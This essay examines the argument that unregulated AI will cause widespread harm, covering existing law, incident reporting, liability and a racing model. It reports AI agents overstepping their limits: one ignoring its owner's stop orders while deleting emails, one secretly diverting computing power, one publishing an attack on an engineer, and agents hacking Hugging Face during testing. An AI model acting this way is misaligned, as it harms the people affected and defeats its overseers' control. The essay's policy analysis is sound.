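# The case that unregulated AI will eventually cause widespread harm

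## What the argument claims

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for software that does work people used to do: chatbots that answer questions, programs that choose what appears in a news feed, systems that drive cars, and agents, which carry out whole tasks on a computer with little supervision. Governments regulate some of this software closely and leave much of the rest to the companies that make it. Many researchers, officials and campaigners argue that if AI stays unregulated, it will eventually cause widespread harm, and that only the timing is uncertain. AI is "unregulated" here to the extent that it lacks binding rules that fit the risk in question and that a public body enforces.

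### Who makes the claim, and how strongly

People who make this case differ a good deal in what they are willing to predict. The economist Daron Acemoglu offers one of the more careful versions. His *Harms of AI* (2021) argues that AI may damage markets, work and democratic politics if companies go on deploying it as they do now and it "remains unregulated". He found no conclusive evidence that these harms were imminent or substantial, and he attributed them to how companies and governments use the technology, which they could change. In a shorter version of the essay, he denied that AI is bound to have disastrous social consequences.

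Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, warned in the Guardian in February 2026 of a Hindenburg-style disaster, a single public failure that ruins trust in a whole technology. The airship Hindenburg burned in 1937, killing 36 people, and the passenger airship business never recovered. Such a disaster would be much more sudden than the slow pressure on wages and privacy that Acemoglu describes.

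In February 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, warned that without urgent guardrails AI risked deepening inequality, amplifying bias and fuelling real-world harm (Sharma, 2026, *AI must be based on inclusivity, accountability and global standards*). In September he went much further, telling the UN Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an "existential risk to humanity" (The Nightly, *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*). In an open letter a week later, he called self-regulation by AI companies "nowhere near sufficient" to address existing harms or to stop advanced models from getting round human safeguards (Global Issues, 2026, *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’*).

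The British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, joined them on 30 November 2026, when he told a committee of senior MPs that the world was at a point where AI "could tip into a technology that creates significant harm" (ABC News, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). He was drawing on a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government body that studies the risks of advanced models. Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) includes the transcript of Burnham reading out the letter's main finding. The institute believes, "though remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. A news agency story published the same day, Lynch and Corbett's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* (2026), opened by reporting his warning that AI could soon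 cause more harm than good without new guardrails. That opening omits the words "highly uncertain", and the institute's sentence does not weigh harm against good.

Acemoglu, Türk and the institute all make their claims conditional, whether on the current path, the lack of guardrails or the current course. They describe what will happen if nothing changes, so an absence of harm after a change of course would not prove them wrong.

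### Terms

Six terms recur in the argument, and people often run them together.

- *Deployment harm* is injury, loss or violation of rights that comes from an AI system in use, whether by fault, by misuse or by its ordinary working. Example: a shop's software correctly predicts which customers are pregnant and targets them with advertisements, which invades their privacy although nothing has malfunctioned.
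- An *incident* is a reported event in which an AI system had a part in harm or near-harm. Example: the November 2026 cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham said the attackers had carried out with the help of AI tools.
- *Exposure* is the number of occasions on which a given harm could occur. Example: the miles that a fleet of driverless taxis covers in a year.
- The *harm rate* is harm divided by exposure. Example: injuries per million of those miles.
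- *Scale* is how many people or how much property a harm reaches in total. Example: a wrong dose that a chatbot recommends to ten thousand patients has a thousand times the scale of one that it recommends to ten.
- *Severity* is how bad the harm is for those it reaches, or how bad a single event is, including whether anyone can undo it. Example: a lost afternoon's work against a lost life.

Counts of AI incidents need particular care. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news of AI incidents and hazards. *UN Human Rights Chief Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) is the monitor's entry for Türk's own speech, so a researcher who counted every entry as an incident would be counting warnings about harm as harm. Burnham told the MPs that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous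 six months combined. That is a steep and worrying rise in incidents, but it is not a harm rate, because Burnham gave no figure for exposure and the statistic doesn't show how many of the attacks did any damage.

Total harm is exposure multiplied by the harm rate. Suppose, to use invented figures, that people have a billion chatbot conversations a day and one in a million ends with advice that injures someone. That makes 1,000 injuries a day. If developers then cut the harm rate to one in ten million while use grows twentyfold, injuries double to 2,000 a day. Much of the disagreement about AI harm comes from one side quoting the rate and the other quoting the total.

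### The argument in six steps

Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI in use does harm at a rate that does not fall to zero.
2. Use is growing, and a few models serve very many people.
3. Companies do not bear the full cost of the harm, and so will not reduce the risk enough.
4. Existing law and later correction do not make up the difference.
5. Widespread harm will therefore come, and only its date is open.
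6. So rules should come first.

Step 1 is hard to deny but proves very little. Ladders injure people at a rate that does not fall to zero, and nobody concludes that ladders will cause a disaster. The argument's conclusion therefore depends on the later steps.

Step 2 involves both growth in use and concentration. Growth in use raises exposure, and so total harm, unless the harm rate falls at least as fast. Concentration changes how the harm is spread over time. If the 1,000 injuries a day in the example above come from thousands of unrelated products, they occur at a fairly steady rate, much as road deaths do. If everyone instead relies on one model with a hidden fault that injures a million people once every thousand days, the long-run average is the same, but the record looks perfect for 999 days. Wooldridge's comparison fits this second pattern, and a good safety record so far is weak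 evidence against it.

Step 3 rests on what economists call an externality, a harm that falls on people other than those who decide to take the risk. Acemoglu considers it naive to expect unregulated markets to strike the right balance between social harm and the profits from hoarding data. He also thinks breaking up the large technology companies would not be enough, since more companies might copy the same business model. Türk's complaint about self-regulation also belongs at this step, although he welcomed a proposal from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that developers slow down enough to put safeguards in place.

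Step 4 denies that the situation can be rescued either by existing law or by correction after the fact, when engineers fix a fault or a legislature acts once it has seen the damage. The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), whose signatories include Nobel prize winners and former heads of government, states that the gap in governance is becoming a crisis. Britain's AI Security Institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). However, existing law covers more than the phrase "unregulated AI" implies. Arkoudas, in *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code*, points out that American regulators already police the software in nuclear reactors, aircraft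 and medical devices, each within its own industry. Where such a regulator does its job, step 4 fails for that use of AI.

The first four steps do not strictly imply the fifth. They establish that AI will do more harm than it would if someone bore the full cost and had to prevent it. For that harm to become widespread, either exposure to AI must grow faster than the harm rate falls for long enough, or a shared failure must reach a great many people at once. Both are plausible, but neither follows from the premises. Critics who regard AI as a normal technology, slow to spread like earlier ones, also doubt that exposure will grow so quickly.

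### Some harm, widespread harm, catastrophe

"Widespread harm will come" also hides a choice between three conclusions of very different strength.

The weakest conclusion is that unregulated AI will harm some people, which a single well-documented case is enough to establish. A stronger one is that AI will seriously harm many people. This needs evidence of both scale and severity, so neither a single death nor a million people each losing ten minutes to a faulty chatbot would be enough. The strongest is that a catastrophe will occur. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that in a study two MIT groups published in June 2026, a panel of 272 experts defined catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to democracy or privacy on the scale of a civilisation. These thresholds are far apart, since a single bad hurricane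 season can cost more than $100 billion. The Hindenburg disaster, which killed 36 people, falls far short of the threshold for deaths. But even a million deaths is about one eight-thousandth of humanity, so an "existential" risk in Türk's sense would be far worse than the panel's definition requires.

Writers can easily slide from the argument's weakest conclusion to its strongest. David Krueger, founder of the organisation Evitable, did so in the Fortune article *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026), which described three events from three successive weeks. An AI agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code. Another agent deleted emails in bulk while its owner, a safety director at Meta, repeatedly told it to stop. A Chinese agent secretly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Krueger called the three events a pattern and moved directly to AIs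 turning against humans.

In these cases, one man's reputation was damaged, one woman lost emails, and someone's computers ran up a bill. The cases are adequate evidence that AI agents harm some people, but without knowing how many agents are in use, a reader cannot tell whether three failures in three weeks is a lot or very few. The harm also does not become more severe from one week to the next. TechRadar's *'The world is in peril'* concedes that reports can increase because people have started looking for them, yet it offers a rising count of mostly minor cases as a reason for alarm.

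The cases still lend some support to Krueger's larger argument. An agent that carries on after its owner orders it to stop is a minor example of the failure that people fear in a much more capable system, and it makes that failure more believable. But the cases give no reason to think that the same failure will occur in a system that controls something vital and that nobody can shut down. Türk's office had a better example. Its spokeswoman, The Nightly reported, pointed to July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That is closer in kind to the feared case, because many agents attacked a real organisation's systems, but it was far less severe.

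### A prediction and a policy

Step 5 is a prediction, which events will confirm or refute, while step 6 is a policy. Judging the policy also requires asking whether the rules would work, what drawbacks they would have, and whether something else could achieve the same goal. A reader can therefore accept either step and reject the other, although the word "so" makes step 6 seem to follow automatically from step 5.

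Arkoudas sets out the standard case, including the claim that it is "only a matter of time" before AI takes a heavy toll, and calls its points reasonable. But he denies that they make a strong argument for stringent regulation of AI as such. He thinks lawmakers should start from a particular harm and regulate that, whatever technology causes it, just as they outlaw stabbing but not knives. He also said in 2024 that ordinary software errors had done far more damage than AI, though the events of 2026 have at least weakened that comparison. His main point does not depend on it, since someone could be certain that harm is coming and still think a general AI law would not address it.

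Burnham wants international agreement on four guardrails, listed in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026): human control of AI systems, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI serves good ends. President Trump has dismissed the need for such guardrails and made winning the AI race against China a national priority. Someone who expected AI to cause widespread harm could still oppose the guardrails, as Trump does, if they thought losing the race would be worse.

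Acemoglu argues for regulation without predicting that harm will come. He found no conclusive evidence of imminent harm, but still proposed a "precautionary regulatory principle" under which rules should slow the use of AI in areas where the damage would be hard to repair once the technology is in use on a large scale. This principle requires only a fair chance of lasting harm. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a set of rules costs $1 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion loss from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. The rules save $2 billion a year on average, twice what they cost, even though in most years the loss would not have happened without them. The case for regulation therefore doesn't depend on the claim that harm "will" happen and "only its date is open", which makes the argument more dramatic and harder to defend.

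The prediction and the policy also affect each other. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about loss of control, recounts in Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* that the head of one AI company expects no effective government action until there is a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The executive considers this the best case. In the worse case, governments stay out and a bigger, perhaps irreversible catastrophe comes later. This executive accepts step 5 and expects the rules of step 6 to come only after a disaster. But step 5 holds only while AI stays unregulated, and a medium-sized disaster might lead governments to regulate it. If so, the widespread harm that proponents predict would make the larger catastrophe less likely, provided people can recover from the first disaster.

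## What counts as unregulated when many laws already apply

Almost every use of AI is already subject to some law. An airline with a chatbot, a bank that scores borrowers with software and a developer of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) all have legal duties. The claim that unregulated AI will cause widespread harm therefore has to be about particular missing rules. Identifying them requires first reviewing the rules that exist.

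### General law

Negligence law makes a company liable when its carelessness injures someone, and product liability covers injuries from a defective design or a missing warning. Consumer protection law forbids deception. Civil rights and fair-lending statutes forbid discrimination in hiring and loans, even when software makes the decision. Chisholm, in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, gives a longer list and observes that AI is not exempt. The California Attorney General's Office took the same position in two 2025 advisories on the duties that existing state law places on companies developing, selling or using AI.

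Courts do apply these laws to AI. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada negligent over a refund policy its chatbot had invented. It rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words, and awarded the customer about 800 Canadian dollars.

American states are now trying to apply the same laws on a much larger scale. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 over the alleged dangers of ChatGPT. PPC Land (2026) counted ten claims, including negligence, deceptive practices and strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges that the company concealed serious risks and suppressed internal warnings, but none of this has been proven.

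### Industry regulators

Some industries have regulators who can act before anyone is hurt. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices, including software, before companies may sell them. Since 2021, the federal road-safety regulator has required companies to report crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems. Financial regulators introduced new curbs on trading after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part.

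These rules work least well for general-purpose chatbots, which are not specific to any industry. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, report that by May 2026 the FDA had not approved any chatbot to diagnose, treat or cure a mental health disorder. Health organisations have been cautious about adopting AI, so people use ordinary chatbots for their health by default. The FDA's rules for treatments therefore do not cover the chatbots people confide in.

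### Laws written for AI

Few statutes deal with AI itself. The most important provisions here are duties to report incidents, because a regulator cannot do much about a harm it never hears of.

| Law | Who must report | What | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems | Serious incidents | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office |
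| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | The state's emergency services office |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | Much the same as in California | The state government |

The European duties leave out a good deal. Article 55 places no duty on a business that builds a service on someone else's model. Article 73 covers such businesses only for uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. Chisholm notes that by October 2026 Brussels was delaying parts of the Act. Until the high-risk rules apply, Article 73 has little effect. Mengesha and colleagues add that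 the authorities that receive the reports have no mandate to pool or publish them, and that the Act's definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that people would ordinarily consider serious.

Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, California instead requires large developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks, and can penalise those that break their commitments. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning: companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise, so they design the safeguards, while public bodies check their claims and gather evidence for later rules. Enforcement then depends on what each company promised. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated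 California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face showed how narrow California's reporting duty is. State officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law makes loss of control over a model reportable when it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack caused neither. Herbosch (2026) points out in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the same attack was reportable in Europe, but he warns that future ones may not be. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom made a mistake by vetoing his broader bill, SB 1047, and signing this one. OpenAI also asked California to strengthen the law after the attack (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation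 from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as a third state with a law of this kind. These laws apply to the makers of the most powerful models. They impose no duties on hospitals, schools or employers that use AI, or on small companies that sell companion chatbots.

### Federal bills and a voluntary accord

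The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI, though Congress spent much of 2026 drafting one. A bipartisan draft in June would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The first version of the FRONTIER Act followed in July and included provisions for independent audits, incident reporting and uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that by mid-September eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor.

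By early December the proposals had become much tougher. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three, each of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

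None of the three is law, and President Trump opposes federal legislation. Instead, six companies signed an accord at the White House in September. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that nobody announced any means of enforcing it. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The accord may change what companies do, but it is not regulation, because a company that misses a deadline breaks no rule that a public body can enforce.

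### The objection that existing law is enough

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who regard AI as a normal technology, think that people who call AI regulation a "wild west" are looking only at rules on models. They argue in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the riskiest uses already face strict limits, such as the FDA's supervision of medical devices. They accept that new uses will need new rules, and cite the curbs on trading prompted by the Flash Crash. The example is a little awkward for their argument because regulators introduced those curbs after the damage had occurred.

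Chisholm thinks lawmakers should start with general law and legislate only when experience reveals a harm it cannot address. He argues that thousands of judges deciding real disputes learn more than legislators imagining hypothetical ones, and that a broad statute drafted amid alarm could put mistaken assumptions into law. He would allow rules before anyone is hurt if lawmakers name the danger, show why current law falls short and fit the remedy to the danger.

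The law professor Zephyr Teachout trusts ordinary law as much as Chisholm does but trusts the AI companies far less. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she accuses them of trying to escape the law by asking for their own regulator, a federal override of state laws and immunity from the rules against collusion. In her view, the threat of liability already deters dangerous products, because investors will not fund a company with too much liability. But she also wants legislators to strengthen existing law and add safety statutes, so she supports regulation as long as it does not replace the courts.

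Her point about investors has since been tested, if imperfectly. Duball reports that Anthropic warned in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and of real-world consequences if its autonomous systems went wrong. Despite these warnings, investors bought about $81 billion of its shares in November, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). They may have thought the legal risk was small or the likely profits were large enough to cover it.

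The main reply to the objection is that general law mostly acts after an injury, and only if someone can prove it. Air Canada's customer had an easy case, with a company to sue, a record of what the chatbot wrote and a definite loss. A job applicant rejected by biased software may not know that software was involved, and cannot compare her score with anyone else's. Many laws prohibit using a cloned voice to steal someone's savings, but the victim often has nobody to sue because the fraudster has vanished. If a suicidal person dies after months of talking with a chatbot, the family must show that the conversations contributed to the death, which the company will dispute.

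General law also does not require anyone to report most of these harms. This matters little for a single large injury, since the victim will usually complain, but a great deal when a fault costs each of a million people fifty dollars. Lawyers could combine those claims into a class action, but somebody has to notice the pattern first. Driverless car crashes are an exception because a regulator demanded filings on them, and Mengesha and colleagues class vehicle crash filings among the strongest evidence available on AI harm.

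Still, courts can help prevent harm, and the reply overstates its case if it assumes otherwise. A company that expects to pay for an injury has a reason to prevent it, and a judge can order a company to stop a dangerous practice. Three recent cases offer evidence of how well this works for AI.

### Three tests of existing law

In January 2026 Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle lawsuits that families had brought over teenagers' suicides and other harm to minors. The families alleged negligence and defective design, among other things. In the most important ruling, in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida had refused to dismiss most of the leading case. She let the family argue that the app was a defective product, and declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The settlement ended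 the cases without a verdict, so no court decided whether the chatbots had caused the harm, and other companies gained no clear rule to follow.

The lawsuits may still have changed the product. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended chats in November 2025, about thirteen months after the first suit, though legislators and regulators were also pressing it by then. This is some evidence for Chisholm and Teachout, who expect liability to improve behaviour. It also shows how slowly liability can work, even with a named defendant and written records of the conversations.

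The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, is at a much earlier stage with Anthropic and OpenAI. It is investigating them, which does not amount to accusing them of a violation or finding one. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations, and it reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

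The commission needed no new law for any of this. It can act against practices that deceive consumers or are likely to injure them substantially, so it does not have to wait for the injury. Its power to penalize is weaker, because it usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of that general ban. It can obtain an order and then fine the company for disobeying it. Even so, Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

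California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, is the hardest test of existing law. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and deceived the public about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, after publicly disclosing 27 (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*).

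OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since July. The first point may not help it much on foreseeability, since a careful company could plan for a problem that every laboratory has identified. But foreseeing a general type of failure is different from foreseeing this attack, and the court has yet to decide whether OpenAI took reasonable precautions or misled anyone.

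Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also seeks $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. If each of the 80 alleged incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total about $400,000, too little to deter OpenAI. If each Californian the company had misled counted as one, and there were a million of them (an invented figure), the total would be $5 billion. Whether existing law deters companies depends heavily on details such as how violations are counted.

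The more novel part of the suit is the claim that OpenAI is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights shared by a community or a substantial number of people. Bonta argues that the company's conduct could endanger critical infrastructure and the public, which is largely a claim about future harm. If a judge accepts that argument, courts will be able to apply general law longer before an injury than the usual reply to Chisholm assumes. If the claim fails, advocates of new rules will be able to cite a specific gap in existing law.

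### Which rule would have prevented which harm

"Unregulated" is therefore a matter of degree, and the same system can be more regulated for one risk than for another. In 2026 a developer of frontier models had to publish a safety framework in California, could be sued for negligence almost anywhere in the United States, and needed no federal statutory licence to train or release a model. Someone who claims only that unregulated AI will cause widespread harm leaves unclear which of these facts is the problem. A testable claim has to specify a missing rule and a harm that the rule would have prevented, which is close to what Chisholm asks of legislators.

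The July attack shows why this is worth doing. The models were still being evaluated, so a requirement for approval before release, like the MONITOR Act's, would have applied too late. The SAFE AI Act would have come closer to addressing the problem, because its government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally. But the attack began during a test, so the rule that fits it best is a binding standard for isolating models under evaluation, with inspectors to check that the isolation works. Broader reporting duties would have helped only indirectly, if officials who could demand changes had learned of earlier losses of control.

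None of these frontier rules would have made much difference for the teenagers who used companion chatbots. They needed a safety standard that chatbots used by minors had to meet in testing before release. Discrimination in hiring is already illegal, but applicants lack a right to learn that software scored them and on what basis. Fraud with cloned voices is also illegal already, and a new rule would do little to reduce it unless it made cloning harder or the fraudster easier to find.

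## Whether companies would prevent the harm without regulation

Not having a rule causes harm only if companies would not voluntarily do what the rule would require. Often they would, because a company that sells a dangerous product can lose its customers and its reputation, and the people who run it rarely want to hurt anyone. In step 3 of the argument, proponents therefore have to explain why sensible managers would knowingly take more risk than the public would accept. They give three reasons: other people suffer much of the harm, a company cannot lose more than it has, and a careful company may lose the market to a careless one.

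### Harm that falls on other people

Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, illustrates externalities with AI coding tools. Suppose such a tool produces code with a security hole, the programmer fails to notice, and thieves use the hole to steal data from users of the finished phone app. Those users suffer most of the harm, though they have never used the coding tool and may not know it exists, while the company that made the tool loses almost nothing. Kolt compares this kind of harm with carbon emissions.

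A lawsuit could make the company pay for the harm, but Kolt sees two obstacles. The toolmaker can blame the programmer for not checking the code, and victims who each lose a little will struggle to organise. Suppose, hypothetically, that a fault costs two million people $40 each and one in a hundred of them recovers the money. The fault does $80 million of damage, but the company pays only $800,000. If preventing the fault would have cost $5 million, the company would have lost money by preventing it, even though society would have saved far more than that.

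Customers may not correct this either. Kolt points out that programmers often cannot judge how secure the tool's code is, so they will not pay more for a safer tool, and developers may not know how to build one.

This argument is limited because companies bear the consequences of some harms much more than others. A bank that buys fraud-detection software will cancel the contract if the software misses fraud. Externalities therefore give companies a reason to neglect harms to bystanders and harms that customers cannot see, but not to neglect safety in general.

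### Losses larger than the company

Even a company that courts always hold responsible can pay only what it has. If a firm has $10 billion in assets and a product with a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 billion in damage, the total expected loss is $5 billion. The firm can lose only its $10 billion, so its expected loss is $100 million, and the victims bear the other $4.9 billion.

If the product would earn the firm $1 billion in profit, releasing it would on average leave the firm $900 million better off and the world $4 billion worse off, counting profit as the only benefit. The firm would also buy little protection. A safeguard that costs $200 million and halves the risk would save the world $2.5 billion on average, but the firm only $50 million.

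Kolt makes the same point about code-writing tools, noting that a flaw in widely used software might do more damage than any one company or insurer could cover. The problem arises only when the damage exceeds what the firm can lose. If the worst outcome caused $5 billion in damage, this firm would bear the full cost.

The example also makes the argument look slightly stronger than it is, because it treats the firm's assets as all its owners could lose. Shareholders in a company valued at $1 trillion could lose far more than its assets, since a disaster might destroy the future profits they paid for. Such a company has a stronger reason to be careful than a small laboratory with little to lose. But no company is worth enough to pay for the harm from a catastrophe that kills millions of people.

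### Racing

In a race, a company may cut back on safety even if it would suffer badly from the resulting disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this, in which teams compete to build the first very powerful AI.

- *Capability* (*c*) is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ.
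- *Safety* (*s*) is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- *The importance of capability* (μ) is that same maximum. When it is high, differences in skill mostly decide the race. When it is low, a team gains a lot by cutting corners.
- *Enmity* (*e*) is how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

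Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the chance that its AI causes a disaster is now higher by ε. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, the team chooses complete safety. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*).

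Extra teams make the race more dangerous. A team in a crowded race is unlikely to win, so it gives up little by making its own AI riskier, yet it gains as much from moving ahead as it would with fewer teams.

Knowledge of capabilities also changes the result. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ set at 2.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
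|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team knows all of them | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to catch up. With two teams and full enmity, a team of capability 1 chooses a safety level of 0.5, but it would have chosen complete safety if it had not known its capability. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the danger depends on how close the race is. The leader can keep a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, *e*, because at that level the runner-up would rather lose than cut its own safety further. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the winner's AI has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

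One exception is that extra teams make the race slightly safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because a weak team is less likely to win. With μ at 4 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent. Another exception is that when both μ and enmity are low, the race can be safer if teams know one another's capabilities than if they know only their own.

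Today's frontier companies are closest to the case in which everyone knows everything, since they publish their scores on capability tests and their leads are short. Anthropic's Dario Amodei describes American companies as "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research.

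Still, the percentages are not reliable forecasts. The model has one race with one prize, while real companies compete through a long series of products and can learn from each other's accidents. It also assumes that safety can only slow a team down. Kolt agrees that safeguards can hamper a system's performance, but many customers will pay for a reliable product, so a safer company may also be ahead in those markets.

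### Transport and social media

Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, expect market forces to give companies enough reason to prevent accidents in many cases, and regulation to cover the rest. They argue that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth buying. Insurers can also charge careless companies more, and injured people can sue.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from driverless cars. Waymo expanded cautiously, and it leads the industry in safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had a worse safety record and shut down. Uber's driverless unit was notorious for its lax approach to safety, and Uber had to sell it. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped cause these results, which is plausible, though the evidence covers only a handful of companies. They also describe regulation's role as "small but helpful", which seems to understate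 it, because by their own account Cruise fell behind largely because regulators took away its licence.

Narayanan and Kapoor note that critics blame the algorithms that choose what people see on social media for many social ills, and that the companies have arguably put too little effort into safety. TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendations. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that social media has gone differently from driverless cars partly because blame is harder to assign. A driverless car company's reputation suffers as soon as one of its cars hits someone. But if a teenager becomes depressed after two years of scrolling, nobody can say which videos contributed or whether she would have become depressed anyway, and researchers still disagree about the effects in general.

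Visible harm was not enough to make cars safe either. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that in the early decades of the car, people did not consider safety to be the manufacturer's responsibility. They saw the crashes but blamed the drivers. In the United States, Congress did not provide for federal safety standards for new cars until 1966. Concern for its reputation will push a company to prevent harm only if people can trace the harm to its product and believe the company should have prevented it. Whether chatbot companies have that responsibility is still unsettled, and the lawsuits over teenagers' suicides ended before a court could decide.

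Narayanan and Kapoor also list older industries, including steamboats, mining and meatpacking, in which companies competed by neglecting safety. They think this competition ended once regulation made companies bear the costs. They reject much of the wider case for alarm about AI, but this history supports step 3.

An injury to a cyclist by a driverless taxi resembles the harms of transport. Insecure code, biased screening of job applicants and gradual dependence on a chatbot are closer to the harms of social media, since the victims may never learn what happened. A catastrophe might be easy to trace to a company that could pay for only a fraction of the damage. Step 3 is therefore strongest for harms that are too diffuse to trace or too large to compensate, and weakest for visible accidents of moderate size, where a company has customers to lose and enough money to be worth suing.

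### What companies disclose

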